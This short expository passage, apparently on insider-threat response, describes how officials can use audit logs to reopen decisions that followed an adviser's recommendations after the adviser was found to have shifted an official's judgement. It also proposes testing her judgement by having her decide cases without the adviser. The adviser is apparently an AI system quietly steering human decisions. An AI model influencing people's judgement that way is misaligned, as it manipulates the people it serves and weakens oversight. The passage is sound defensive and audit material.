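An insider-threat programme is better at finding decisions to reopen than at changing the people who made them. Once an audit has revealed a shift in judgement, officials can use the log to find decisions that followed the adviser's recommendations, starting with those that are still reversible. Dismissing an official would achieve little, because she acted in good faith and her successor would work with the same adviser. She could instead decide cases without the adviser for some months, then re-decide another set of old cases to check whether her judgement had changed.
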